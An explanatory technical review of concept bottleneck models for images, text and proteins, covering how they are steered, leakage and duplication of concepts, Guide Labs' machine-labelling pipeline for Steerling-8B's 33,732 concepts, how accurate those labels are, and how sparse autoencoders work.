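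Freezing the generator has other disadvantages. Its layers never adapt to the concepts, so the bottleneck can probably control only what the generator already represents in an accessible form. Sending every image through the CB-AE raised a StyleGAN2 generator's FID from 7.66 to 9.52, a much larger loss of quality than Ismail and colleagues found when they trained the whole network together. In a diffusion model, Kulkarni and colleagues use the bottleneck only for the 400 least noisy of 1,000 noise levels, because very noisy images don't show their concepts clearly. The unmodified generator therefore shapes the image alone during the earlier, noisier steps.

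The concept controller avoids the loss of quality, with an FID of 7.65, but it is not a bottleneck. The generator doesn't produce the image from the concept scores, so the scores can't explain how the image was made. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge this and present the controller as a tool for control. They also note that steerability doesn't measure side effects, so an edit that adds a smile and changes the hair still counts as a success.

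Increasing the number of concepts from 8 to 40 barely changed accuracy or steerability on the eight concepts that both versions share. This is encouraging, though 40 is still a small number. Sparse autoencoders can find far more concepts in a trained model. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines these autoencoders with a labelled bottleneck to steer an image generator.

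### Text with two to fourteen concepts

CB-LLM, the system in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* by Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, also starts with a finished model but retrains it along with the bottleneck. The main version uses Llama3-8B, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The model's hidden state feeds two parallel layers. One has a variable for each named concept, and the other, the unsupervised layer, is the unnamed channel. A linear output layer combines both to score each possible next token.

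For generation, Sun and colleagues avoided labelling by using the categories of four existing text collections as concepts. The film reviews and Yelp reviews each have two categories, positive and negative. A news collection has four, and the encyclopedia collection DBpedia has 14, such as "company", "athlete" and "plant". Training on at most 100,000 texts per collection took about as long as ordinary fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data).

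The output layer might get the topic from the unsupervised layer instead of the concept variables. To discourage this, Sun and colleagues add a linear classifier during training that predicts the concept from the unsupervised layer alone. They train the classifier to predict accurately and the unsupervised layer to prevent it from doing so, a method called adversarial training. The unsupervised layer's loss is $\sum p \log p$, where the $p$ are the classifier's probabilities for the concepts. With two concepts and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is −0.33. It reaches its minimum of −0.69 when both are 0.5, which means the classifier can't distinguish the concepts. They discard the classifier after training.

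To steer the model, Sun and colleagues set one concept variable to 100 and the others to 0, then have it generate 100 tokens without a prompt. A separate classifier then checks the text's category. With n concepts, a model unaffected by this setting would match the chosen concept by chance one time in n.

| Collection | Concepts | Guessing | Steering without adversarial training | Steering with it | Perplexity, CB-LLM / ordinary model |
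|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 50% | 57% | 82% | 116.2 / 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 50% | 69% | 95% | 13.0 / 6.6 |
| News | 4 | 25% | 52% | 85% | 18.3 / 12.5 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 7% | 21% | 76% | 37.6 / 41.5 |

Adversarial training greatly improves steering in every case, although steering was already better than guessing without it. These success rates are much higher than those for images, but the tasks are hardly comparable. Choosing the topic of a text that has no prompt is easy because there is no context favoring a different topic.

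The perplexities measure how fluent the original Llama3-8B finds the text that each model writes. CB-LLM does worse than the ordinary model on three of the four collections, with about twice the perplexity on Yelp reviews. Sun and colleagues consider the differences unimportant because broken text can score around 500. That seems fair as a judgment of grammar, but the test doesn't measure how well the model predicts text written by people, and a model that writes only stock phrases would do well on it.

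They also built a chatbot with four concepts: harmless request, harmful request, harmless reply and toxic reply. It recognised harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy, and changing the reply concepts had the intended effect 91% of the time.

Their classifiers use more concepts, from 208 to 476 per collection, which would have been expensive to label with earlier methods. Text Bottleneck Models, a 2023 design by Ludan and colleagues, use GPT-4 to judge whether each concept applies to each text and pass the answers to a simple predictor. Labelling DBpedia's 560,000 training texts for 476 concepts this way would take 266,560,000 queries. The published experiments used at most about 250 texts per collection. After training, the predictor still needs GPT-4's answers for every new text.

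CB-LLM replaces the queries with a sentence-embedding model, a small network that converts a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The model processes each text and each concept name once, and the score for a concept in a text is the dot product of their lists. Labelling all of DBpedia took 1.7 hours. Sun and colleagues also had Llama3-8B answer a question for every pair of text and concept, which took 8.8 hours for only 1,000 texts. At that speed the full collection would take about 4,900 hours, roughly 3,000 times as long.

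These labels are quicker to produce but less reliable. A review that complains about the lack of good breakfast options is similar in wording to "good breakfast options", so it can wrongly score high on that concept. Sun and colleagues correct such errors using the known category of each text. ChatGPT had proposed the concepts separately for each category, so they set a concept's score to zero whenever the text belongs to a different category. This raised accuracy by about 3.6 percentage points on average, to roughly the level of an ordinary classifier. Human raters gave the resulting concept variables an average of 4.1 out of 5 for how well they matched their names, compared with 2.8 for variables trained on Llama's labels. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Text Bottleneck Models, because GPT-4 would probably have given better labels than Llama3-8B. The correction isn't available to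 a general language model, because open web text has no such categories.

### Proteins, where a program can supply labels

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. Many of its properties have exact definitions. Aromaticity, for instance, is the share of letters in the string that are F, W or Y, so a chain of 200 amino acids with 18 of these letters has an aromaticity of 0.09. A program can calculate this for millions of proteins with little compute, and annotators have nothing to disagree about. Concepts like "formal tone" or "football" have no such exact definition.

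In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained models with 718 named concepts and between 24 million and 3 billion parameters. A standard program calculated only 14 of the concepts, including molecular weight, electric charge and how strongly the protein repels water. The other 704 came from Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists record what a protein does, where in the cell it works and which organism it comes from. These labels took considerable work to produce, but other people had already done it. The researchers left out rare annotations.

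Most proteins have no recorded value for most concepts. The concept loss skips these missing entries so that the model doesn't learn to treat unrecorded concepts as absent. Any large concept vocabulary for text has the same problem of missing values.

The model learns by filling in masked amino acids, much as Steerling-8B fills in masked words. At 24 million parameters, its perplexity on 10,000 antibodies was 4.29, better than the 8.20 of LBSTER, an ordinary protein model of the same size. At 150 million, it did worse than LBSTER, scoring 3.20 against 2.97. At 3 billion, it scored 2.50 and ESM2, a widely used model from Meta, scored 3.01, although differences in training data could explain that gap. These results don't suggest that the concepts greatly reduce quality, but they are weak evidence about a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens, because a protein model chooses among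 only 33.

To test control, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues masked the 5% of a protein that most affected a concept, set the concept to its highest or lowest value, and had the model fill in the masked parts. The property moved in the requested direction nearly every time, over 15 percentage points more often than with conventional models that receive the properties as extra input. The average change was about three times as large as with those models. When they changed water repulsion and charge together, both moved in the requested direction in 94% of cases, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Larger models were no better at this than small ones.

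Success here only requires the value to move in the right direction, which is a much weaker standard than making a smile appear. The tests also cover only the 14 calculated properties, about 2% of the vocabulary, because only these can be recalculated for a newly designed protein. The same formulas make these properties easy to label and easy to check. Checking whether a new protein has one of the other 704 properties could require a laboratory experiment.

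The formulas also let researchers inspect the model directly. The output layer is linear, so the weight between a concept and an amino acid should agree with known chemistry. As expected, the weights for aromaticity were high for F, W and Y. In a version that the researchers deliberately trained badly, those weights were close to zero, and changing the concept had no effect. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (2026) applies the approach to small molecules, which also have many properties that a program can calculate.

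### Leakage and duplicated concepts

All of these models can have two problems, leakage through the named variables and duplication. In duplication, the unnamed channel carries a copy of a named concept, such as the bird's crest, so editing the named variable may change nothing.

Leakage can occur even when every concept prediction is correct. Suppose a model gives "smiling" a probability of 0.95 for smiling women and 0.85 for smiling men. Both predictions are correct and the concept loss is small, but the "smiling" variable also carries information about the person's sex that later layers can use. A user who sets the variable to 1 may get a more feminine face as well as a smile. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of leakage, where a variable reveals other concepts, from leakage where it reveals more about the output than the true concept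 would.

An unnamed channel can reduce this pressure. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), Sawada and Nakamura argued in 2022 that leakage happens because the bottleneck is too small for everything the model needs, so the extra information ends up in the concept variables. They proposed adding unlabelled concepts to hold it. But this channel can also hold information that belongs in the named concepts.

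Leakage also depends on how the model represents its named concepts. In the image generators of Ismail and colleagues, the lists of numbers for "smiling" differ for every picture, so they have plenty of room to encode hair colour or lighting as well, and the researchers list leakage among the method's limitations. The protein model is stricter because it gives each concept one fixed list of numbers, which it multiplies by the concept's value. During training, the later layers receive the true value instead of the model's estimate, so they cannot learn to extract other information from differences between estimates such as 0.95 and 0.85. This prevents leakage through the named variables but not through the unnamed channel.

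The results for CB-LLM on DBpedia show how serious duplication can be. Without adversarial training, the concept variables identified a text's category with 99.3% accuracy, but steering with them worked only 21% of the time. This can happen because the concept loss only requires the variables to be accurate and doesn't require the output layer to use them.

The orthogonality loss is meant to prevent this, but it can fail. For example, the list for "smiling" could be (1, 0) when the person smiles and (−1, 0) otherwise, while the unnamed list is (0, 1) for a smile and (0, −1) otherwise. The two lists are perpendicular in every case, so the loss is zero. But the unnamed list fully duplicates the concept, so editing "smiling" has no effect on later layers that use only the unnamed list. The loss misses this duplication because it compares the lists' directions within each example, and duplication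 depends on how the lists vary together across examples.

Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues write that the orthogonality loss encourages separation but doesn't guarantee it, and that some concept information can remain in the unnamed part. The loss still helped in the GAN experiments, where steerability was 25.6% with all the losses, 19.9% without the orthogonality loss and 11.0% without the concept loss.

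Adversarial training would catch the copied smile, because a linear classifier can easily tell (0, 1) from (0, −1), but it misses copies that no linear classifier can detect. Suppose the unnamed channel has two variables and uses (1, 1) for "goal", (−1, −1) for "referee", (1, −1) for "shares" and (−1, 1) for "profit", all equally often. Each variable is positive half the time in sport and half the time in business, so a linear classifier achieves its lowest loss by giving both topics a probability of 50% in every case. The output layer can still use the two variables together to pick the exact word, and therefore the topic. CB-LLM's high steering rates suggest that its training mostly didn't find such codes. A stronger classifier would detect more of them, but it would need more computation and make training less stable.

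Kulkarni and colleagues address the problem more directly by training with practice edits that leave the unnamed list unchanged, so a decoder that relies on a copy in that list gets a high loss. Adding the penalties for failed edits raised steerability from 6.5% to 20.6% with labels from CLIP, but only from 38.7% to 40.3% with labels from trained classifiers. Each practice edit requires generating an image and classifying it. With 40 concepts, each one can be edited many times during training, but with tens of thousands, most would rarely be edited.

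The other losses also become harder to apply as the vocabulary grows. CB-LLM's adversarial classifier assumes that each text has exactly one concept, whereas a chunk of Steerling-8B's training text has several. Making a separate yes-or-no prediction for each concept would easily fix this. A harder problem is how little the unnamed channel might be able to carry. If the only named concepts are "sport" and "business", the channel can keep grammar, style and every other subject. With 33,732 named concepts, almost anything meaningful in a text is related to at least one of them, and removing all of it could leave the channel with too little to be useful.

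Orthogonality has a geometric limit when all concepts share one hidden state. Steerling-8B has far more named directions than its hidden state has dimensions, so an unnamed direction could be perpendicular to all of them only if the named ones were confined to part of the space. The model instead uses an independence loss for the same purpose.

Edits can fail even without a duplicate. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, use a bottleneck to make small changes to existing photographs, with concepts that still come from CelebA's 40 attributes. Adding a smile worked in 97.9% of cases, but adding a beard while keeping the person female worked in only 1.3%, compared with 74.8% for a method that steers with an external classifier. They attribute the low rate to the rarity of bearded women in the training photographs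 and treat it as a strength because the edited images stay realistic, but it is a failure of control for a user who has explicitly set both concepts. Their network also has connections that carry image details around the bottleneck, which may help preserve the original face.

Such gaps will be more common in a larger vocabulary. Forty attributes form 780 pairs, and a large photograph collection contains examples of most of them. Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts, which form about 569 million pairs. Many of these pairs will never occur in the training text, even if each concept works well separately.

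## Building and labelling a library of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs had no existing dataset or formula that could supply concept labels for a general language model. It had to work out what the concepts were and then label about 11 billion chunks of text with them. Software did almost all of this work, and people checked small samples.

### The cost of labelling by hand

The table shows how long one person would need to check every concept in every example, at one second per judgement and 2,000 working hours a year. The faces are from CelebA, which has about 200,000 photographs according to Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*

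| Collection | Examples | Concepts | Judgements | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 11,788 | 312 | 3.7 million | 6 months |
| Faces | about 200,000 | 40 | 8 million | 13 months |
| Steerling-8B's training text | about 11 billion | 33,732 | 370 trillion | 51 million years |

The last figure is far too low, because one second might be enough to see whether a person is smiling but not to read a paragraph.

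Nearly all of these judgements would also be wasted, because if a chunk contains about eight of the concepts, 99.98% of the answers are "no". Listing only the concepts present avoids this and saves storage. Recording every answer as a single bit would take about 46 terabytes, while a list of eight two-byte concept numbers per chunk takes about 180 gigabytes.

### From documents to tags

Guide Labs' labelling pipeline, Atlas, started from 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, encyclopedia articles, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. A program cut these into 44 million chunks by adding whole sentences until a chunk reached about 150 tokens. The limit was 256 for mathematics and code, where a single idea often takes more space. Labelling chunks cost more than labelling whole documents would have, but a long document can cover several unrelated subjects, and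 a model asked to label it tends to write a general summary.

A language model with 24 billion parameters then described each chunk with tags, which are short free-form phrases. It filled in four to six fields that depended on the type of text. For web text, the fields covered the main topic, purpose, tone and minor details. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) gives the example of a passage about a myth in which a farmer and a god compete to marry the goddess Inanna. The passage's tags include "mesopotamian-mythology", "goddess-suitors" and "character-conflicts". The model produced about 500 million tags, or 11 per chunk.

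The tagger could not pick concepts from a list because no suitable list existed. Madsen and colleagues considered and rejected a dictionary of 40,000 common words, directions found by sparse autoencoders, and concept sets made for single tasks. Even with a finished list, the tagger would have had to take into account 33,732 names, or about 135,000 tokens at four tokens per name, to label a 150-token chunk. Letting the tagger write its own tags also leads to less harmful mistakes, because later steps can merge two tags for the same idea but can't recover an idea that no tag mentions.

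The tagger's size mattered more for reliability than for understanding. If just 1% of answers had the wrong format, about 440,000 chunks would be unusable. Microsoft's small Phi models followed the format but got stuck repeating themselves. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, wrote better tags but often filled in the wrong number of fields. Mistral-Small-3.1, with 24 billion parameters, was the smallest model tested that stayed reliable over millions of chunks. Software that forces output into a fixed format might have made Qwen2.5-7B good enough.

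### From tags to concepts

Guide Labs grouped tags with similar meanings into clusters. It first used a sentence-embedding model to turn each of the 14 million different tags into a list of 768 numbers, then applied k-means, a standard grouping method. K-means starts with $k$ centre points, assigns each tag to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its tags, and repeats the last two steps until little changes.

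The number of clusters, $k$, has to be chosen in advance. If it is too small, clusters mix unrelated ideas, and if it is too large, one idea is split across several clusters. Guide Labs tried nine values, up to 100,000. The usual statistics, which compare how tight the clusters are with how far apart they lie, could not distinguish nearby values of $k$. So Guide Labs had Mistral, the model that had written the tags, rate from 1 to 10 how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, using sets of ten tags from the cluster's centre, its edge and random positions. The ratings rose with $k$ and levelled off between 40,000 and 80,000 clusters.

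Guide Labs chose 80,000 clusters, the top of that range. Using so many is more likely to split one idea across several clusters, but a later step can merge them, whereas a cluster that mixes ideas is useless.

It then removed every cluster that scored below 9 at the centre, 8 for random tags or 7 at the edge. Monson and colleagues report that 17,443 clusters failed, more than a fifth of the total. The library lost any idea that only these clusters covered.

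For each remaining cluster, Mistral generated a name of up to six words and a one-sentence description from 50 to 100 of the cluster's tags. Many names were nearly the same, so a program linked concepts whose names and descriptions had very similar embeddings. It then identified groups of concepts with many links among them, and Mistral generated one new name for each group. The first round required a cosine similarity of 0.95, and later rounds required 0.90 and 0.85.

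| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Documents | 6.6 million |
| Chunks | 44 million |
| Tags | about 500 million |
| Different tags | about 14 million |
| Clusters | 80,000 |
| Clusters that passed the coherence test | 62,557 |
| Concepts after the first round of merging | about 39,000 |
| Concepts after the last round | about 33,606 |
| Concepts including the fixed lists | 33,732 |

The fixed lists contain about 126 labels that people defined directly: roughly 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for subjects related to AI alignment.

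If Guide Labs had stopped after one round of merging, the library would have about 5,000 more concepts. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) used an improved version of the pipeline and found only 16,790 concepts in 10 billion tokens of educational web text.

The choice of documents also affects which subjects get many concepts. Science accounts for 38% of the library, technology and social sciences for 15% each, and medicine for 8%. Madsen and colleagues say this reflects the training text, but the 6.6 million documents included roughly equal numbers from six categories, one of them mathematics. In Steerling-8B's main training run, the two dedicated mathematics collections make up only about 2% of the tokens, and web text 84%. Mathematics therefore probably has more concepts than its share of the training text would justify, with over 3,700 in analysis, geometry and algebra alone,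 and everyday subjects probably have fewer.

Merging also loses detail. In the myth about Inanna, "goddess-suitors" becomes "Divine Feminine Figures", and "character-conflicts" becomes "Interpersonal disputes". Someone reading only the concepts would not learn that the story is about a marriage.

### A small model that labels the rest

The tagger had described 44 million chunks, but Steerling-8B needed labels for about 11 billion, so Guide Labs used the tagged chunks to train a much smaller annotator model. Each tag belongs to a cluster that, if it survived, belongs to a concept, so a chunk tagged "icy-satellites" gets the label "Planetary moons". Guide Labs selected about 2.9 million chunks, with a minimum number of examples for each concept so that enough rare concepts were included. It trained the annotator on 2.3 million of these chunks and kept 597,000 for testing.

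The annotator uses an encoder with 0.6 billion parameters to turn each chunk into a list of 1,024 numbers. Each concept from the clusters has a list of the same length, and its score for the chunk is the dot product of the two lists. For example, with lists of only two numbers, a chunk might be (0.8, 0.6), "Planetary moons" (1, 0.5) and "Baking" (−0.5, 1). The scores are 1.1 and 0.2, so with a threshold of 0.7 the chunk is labelled only "Planetary moons". Labels for tone, demographic groups and alignment come from simpler classifiers that use the same encoder.

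With this design, the compute needed for labelling depends almost entirely on the amount of text and very little on the number of concepts. Processing an average chunk takes about 160 billion FLOPs, while computing 33,606 dot products takes about 70 million, so doubling the library would add less than 0.1% to the total. However, a larger library still requires more training examples for rare concepts.

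The harder problem is that the training labels are positive-only, meaning they record which concepts are present but never which are absent. If the tagger leaves out "volcanoes" for a passage that mentions them, ordinary training would count the concept as absent and teach the annotator to repeat the omission. Training only on the recorded labels would also fail, because the annotator could get a perfect loss by assigning every concept to every chunk.

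Guide Labs combines a loss on the recorded labels with a method called non-negative positive-unlabelled learning. In its standard form, this method estimates how much the annotator should be penalised for chunks that really lack a concept:

$$\text{penalty for true absences} = A_{\text{all}} - \pi A_{\text{labelled}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{all}}$ is the average loss over all chunks, computed as if the concept were absent from all of them. $A_{\text{labelled}}$ is the same average over only the chunks labelled with the concept, and $\pi$ is the share of chunks that really contain it. Suppose $\pi$ is 10% and the annotator gives the concept a probability of 0.9 in labelled chunks. Treating it as absent there gives a loss of $-\ln(0.1) = 2.30$. If the average over all chunks is 0.30, the penalty for true absences is $0.30 - 0.1 \times 2.30 = 0.07$. The subtraction removes the 0.23 that came from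 chunks that do contain the concept.

When the annotator memorises its training examples, this estimate can fall below zero, and the method then replaces it with zero. The method also requires an estimate of $\pi$, which is hard to get for rare concepts, and it assumes that the labelled examples resemble the unlabelled ones. That assumption may not hold here, since a tagger is more likely to overlook a passing mention than a main topic.

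### From chunk labels to tokens

A label applies to a whole chunk, but Steerling-8B computes concept activations at every token. During training, it therefore combines the activations into the probability that at least one token expresses the concept:

$$P = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t),$$

where $k_t$ is the concept's activation at token $t$. The product covers only the tokens that the training procedure has blanked out.

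Suppose three tokens in a chunk are blank, and "Planetary moons" has activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on them. The probability that none of the three tokens expresses the concept is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.216$, so $P = 0.784$. If the chunk has the label, the loss is $-\ln(0.784) = 0.24$. If it doesn't, the loss is $-\ln(0.216) = 1.53$.

The label doesn't identify which of the three tokens is about moons, and training favours whichever token already has the highest activation. Each activation is a raw score passed through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1, and a small change in that score changes $P$ by $k_t(1 - P)$ times as much. Training on a labelled chunk therefore pushes the third token's score up seven times as hard as the first's. This can reinforce early assignments of a concept to a token, whether or not they are correct.

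The word that expresses a concept can also be outside the blanks. If "moon" is visible and only "the" and "of" are blank, the loss still requires at least one of those two positions to activate "Planetary moons". A blank position can do this because its hidden state includes context, but the activation is then a poor guide to which word expresses the concept.

Small activations add up for absent concepts. With 75 blanks and an activation of 0.01 at each, $P$ is 53%. Lowering $P$ to 1% requires activations of about 0.0001, so the model has to keep more than 33,000 concepts near zero.

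Steerling-8B's concept loss also drops the annotator's careful treatment of missing labels and counts every concept that isn't on a chunk's list as absent. If the annotator overlooked "Planetary moons" in the example, the model's loss is 1.53 for a correct prediction. The protein models avoided this by leaving missing entries out of the loss, but their recorded values included both positive and negative examples. A text model with only positive labels would need another source of negative examples.

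### The computing cost

Guide Labs needed the small annotator because running the 24-billion-parameter tagger on the full training corpus would have taken roughly as much compute as training Steerling-8B itself. A model uses about two FLOPs per parameter to read one token, and the corpus has about 1.5 trillion tokens, so the tagger would need $2 \times 24 \times 10^9 \times 1.5 \times 10^{12} = 7.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. Madsen and colleagues give $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ for training Steerling-8B.

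| Labelling step | Estimated FLOPs | Compared with training Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 24-billion tagger reads all the text | 7.2 × 10²² | 95% |
| 0.6-billion annotator reads all the text | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 2.4% |
| 24-billion tagger reads the 44 million sample chunks | 0.3 × 10²¹ | 0.4% |

Steerling-8B's main training run used 320 Nvidia A100 chips for about 21 days. At that run's speed, the first option would take about 170,000 chip-hours and the second about 4,300.

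The tagger must also read instructions and write out its tags. If that adds 360 tokens to an average chunk of 136, labelling everything with it would take about three and a half times as much compute as training the model. Storing the computation for the fixed instructions and reusing it would avoid much of this extra compute. Tagging the sample has the same overhead, so Guide Labs' approach probably took around 3–4% of the compute used for the training run. Training the annotator added very little.

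Labelling a large vocabulary therefore takes little computation, and a second model trained on the same text can reuse the labels. However, labels that take less computation to produce are less accurate.

### How accurate the labels are

Guide Labs checked the labels by having a language model rate each one's relevance to its chunk from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 means the concept is moderately present, and a 2 means the connection is weak or superficial.

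| What the model rated | Labels rated | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | 21.3 million | 3.62 |
| Concepts inherited from the tags | 12.2 million | 3.50 |
| Concepts predicted by the annotator for new chunks | 4.93 million | 2.94 |

Turning tags into concepts reduced accuracy only a little, but replacing the tagger with the small annotator reduced it a good deal. Steerling-8B learned from the annotator's labels, so a typical label it learned from is slightly less than moderately relevant. Part of the drop may come from the annotator assigning about eight concepts per chunk, compared with about four from the tags, since the additional ones are probably less relevant. The earlier scores from Monson and colleagues, mostly 3.5 to 4.3, were for chunks the annotator had seen in training.

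Guide Labs counts a rating of 2 or more as a success, which gives success rates of 97.5% for tags and 98.0% for inherited concepts. It justifies this low threshold by saying that the tags were meant to capture minor details too. But a passage that only touches on a subject is a poor example for teaching a model what the concept means.

Mistral did the rating, and it had also written the tags, judged the clusters and named the concepts. If it gets a subject wrong, it may repeat the error at every stage. People also rated samples of 50 chunks for the tags and inherited concepts, and their scores were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's. This is some reassurance, but 50 chunks can cover only a small part of the library.

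These ratings also can't reveal missing labels, because the model only rated labels that the pipeline had assigned. An annotator that found one obvious concept in each chunk and overlooked seven others would score very well. Omissions matter because Steerling-8B's loss treats a missing label as evidence that the concept is absent.

Some labels may be accurate but barely distinguish one chunk from another. Chunks in the FineWeb collection have an average of 14.73 labels, 6.90 of which describe tone. Monson reports that "matter-of-fact" applies to 84% of chunks and "Informational" to 80%.

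### Whether people recognise the concepts

A language model can give a convincing name to a group of tags that have little in common. Madsen and colleagues tested for this in a two-part study.

For each concept, the researchers listed the words that were unusually common in chunks with that label. They ranked the words by lift, which is a word's frequency in those chunks divided by its frequency in all chunks. If "crater" made up 0.2% of the words in chunks about moons and 0.004% of words overall, its lift would be 50. Nine people then saw the lists for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names, and wrote their own name for each list. They also rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words pointed to a single concept.

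Of 303 responses, 55% gave a rating of 4 or 5, 27% gave a 3, and 17% gave a 1 or 2 (the words looked incoherent). A low rating doesn't always mean a bad concept, since wrong labels or an abstract subject could also make the list of words look incoherent. Raters agreed only moderately, with a unanimous verdict on whether a concept was coherent in 53% of cases.

In the second part, eight people rated how well different names fitted the same word lists. They did not know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

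| Source of the name | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| People in the first part | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A different concept from nearby in the subject classification | 2.08 |
| Deliberately generic filler | 1.62 |

Raters clearly preferred the real names to those of related concepts, so they were not accepting just any plausible name. In direct comparisons, raters chose the Atlas name over a human one 62% of the time (95% confidence interval: 58% to 66%). The advantage was 0.52 points for coherent word lists and 0.22 for incoherent ones, which suggests that Mistral was describing a real pattern.

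The comparison was not quite even, because Mistral had seen 50 to 100 tags for each cluster, while people had only the word list and sometimes lacked knowledge of the field. But this matters little for the main purpose of finding out whether the names make sense to readers.

The sample is a greater limitation. The second part covered 34 concepts, or one in a thousand. Having eight people rate the same concept makes the result for that concept more certain but provides no information about the others. The 17% also can't simply be applied to the whole library, because the researchers chose ten concepts from each large subject area, so science made up a tenth of the sample but 38% of the library. The study gives good reason to trust the naming method in general, but a user can't assume that a particular concept is sound without checking it.

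### Evidence from machine-labelled images

Image classifiers are a better test of machine labelling because some image collections already have human labels for comparison. Many recent classifiers use models instead of people to choose and label concepts. A language model generates concepts for each class, and a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, labels the ones that appear in each picture.

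Both steps can go wrong. Debole and colleagues looked at concept lists that language models had written for identifying birds. The lists were long, with 370, 723 and at least 2,000 concepts in three systems, compared with 112 in the standard human set. They included "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and many descriptions of birdsong, which no photograph can show. The original researchers' filters had missed these. Atlas is less prone to this error because its concepts come from descriptions of real text, and each has supporting passages.

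For the second step, they gave vision-language models the human concept lists and compared the models' labels with human ones. Precision falls when a model assigns labels that people did not, and recall falls when it misses labels that people assigned.

| Labelling model | Birds: precision / recall | Faces | Simple 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
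| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

The best model for birds was nearly useless on computer-generated shapes, even though the concepts were as simple as "red wall" and "cube shaped object". Debole and colleagues suspect that these images were too different from the models' training data. LLaVA's good precision on birds also calls for caution, because its question named the species and the reference labels are the same for every bird of a species. It could have answered from general knowledge without using the picture.

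These models are small and older, and current ones would make fewer mistakes. But the results show how much one labelling model's reliability can vary between subjects. Atlas uses a single annotator to label everything from web fiction to algebra, and its average score could hide similar differences.

Poor labels are also easy to overlook, because the final predictions may stay good. On the 3D shapes, the task was to detect a red pill-shaped object. A classifier trained on CLIP's labels scored 0.96 out of 1, almost as high as the 0.99 of one trained on true labels. But its concept accuracy was only 0.31, compared with 0.99 for the classifier trained on true labels. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain that a linear classifier can predict well from a large enough concept layer even when the concepts are random. Steerling-8B's concept layer is very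 large, so fluent text is not evidence that its labels were right.

A few human labels can correct many of the errors in machine labels. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) have experts label a small share of the images. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then extends these labels to images that the vision-language model represents similarly. It also estimates the uncertainty of each label, which helps to choose the concepts experts should label next. With as little as 1% of the images labelled by experts, the concepts were more accurate than those based on machine labels alone.

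Checking 1% of CelebA would take about 80,000 judgements, or 22 hours at one second each. Checking every concept in 1% of the 44 million chunks that Atlas started from would take 15 billion judgements. It would be more practical to check only labels that the annotator has assigned. Checking twenty chunks per concept would take about 675,000 judgements, or about a year of work for one person at ten seconds each. This would identify concepts with unreliable labels, but to find the labels that the annotator missed, people would have to read chunks without its suggestions.

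## Finding concepts inside a trained model

Guide Labs fixed the meaning of each concept first and then needed labels to train Steerling-8B on it. Researchers can also work in the reverse order. A network trained in the ordinary way already represents many ideas, so they can separate these into variables, look at what activates each one, and only then name it. This needs no labelled training data, but researchers have to train a dictionary of variables, name its entries and check the names. For dictionaries of ordinary size, training and naming now cost very little, and most of the difficulty is in checking the names.

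### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which Anthropic used on Claude 3 Sonnet. The researcher first runs the model over a large amount of text and collects its hidden states at one layer. For each hidden state $x$, the autoencoder computes a score for every dictionary entry, much as an output layer scores tokens, and replaces negative scores with zero. It then multiplies each entry's direction by its score and adds up the results to get a rebuilt state $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the directions and the scoring to minimise

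$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is the score of entry $j$. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises high scores, which pushes most of them to zero.

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the dictionary has three entries. To keep the arithmetic short, we compute each entry's score using that entry's own direction.

| Entry | Direction | Score for the state (2, 0.1) | Score after removing negatives |
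|---|---|---|---|
| football | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2 |
| law | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.91 | 0 |
| cooking | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1.09 | 0 |

The rebuilt state is (2, 0), so the squared error is 0.01. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the total loss is 0.21.

Three concepts fit into two dimensions here because only one is active. If a passage contains football and law at strength 2 each, the hidden state is (1, 1.74). Both entries then get a score of about 1, half the true value, because their directions partly cancel. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, the directions can be nearly perpendicular, so these errors are much smaller.

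The autoencoder learns this direction because it helps rebuild hidden states. Nothing in the loss refers to football, and the name in the table is a guess someone made later. Many newer versions drop the penalty on scores and keep only the $k$ strongest scores.

### The cost of training a dictionary

The largest well-known dictionaries date from 2024, when OpenAI trained one with 16 million entries for GPT-4 and Anthropic trained the one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. Dictionaries for open models are often far smaller. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries and descriptions of their entries, has one with about 65,000 entries for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. It also hosts dictionaries for Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Olmo 3, several of them credited to a single researcher.

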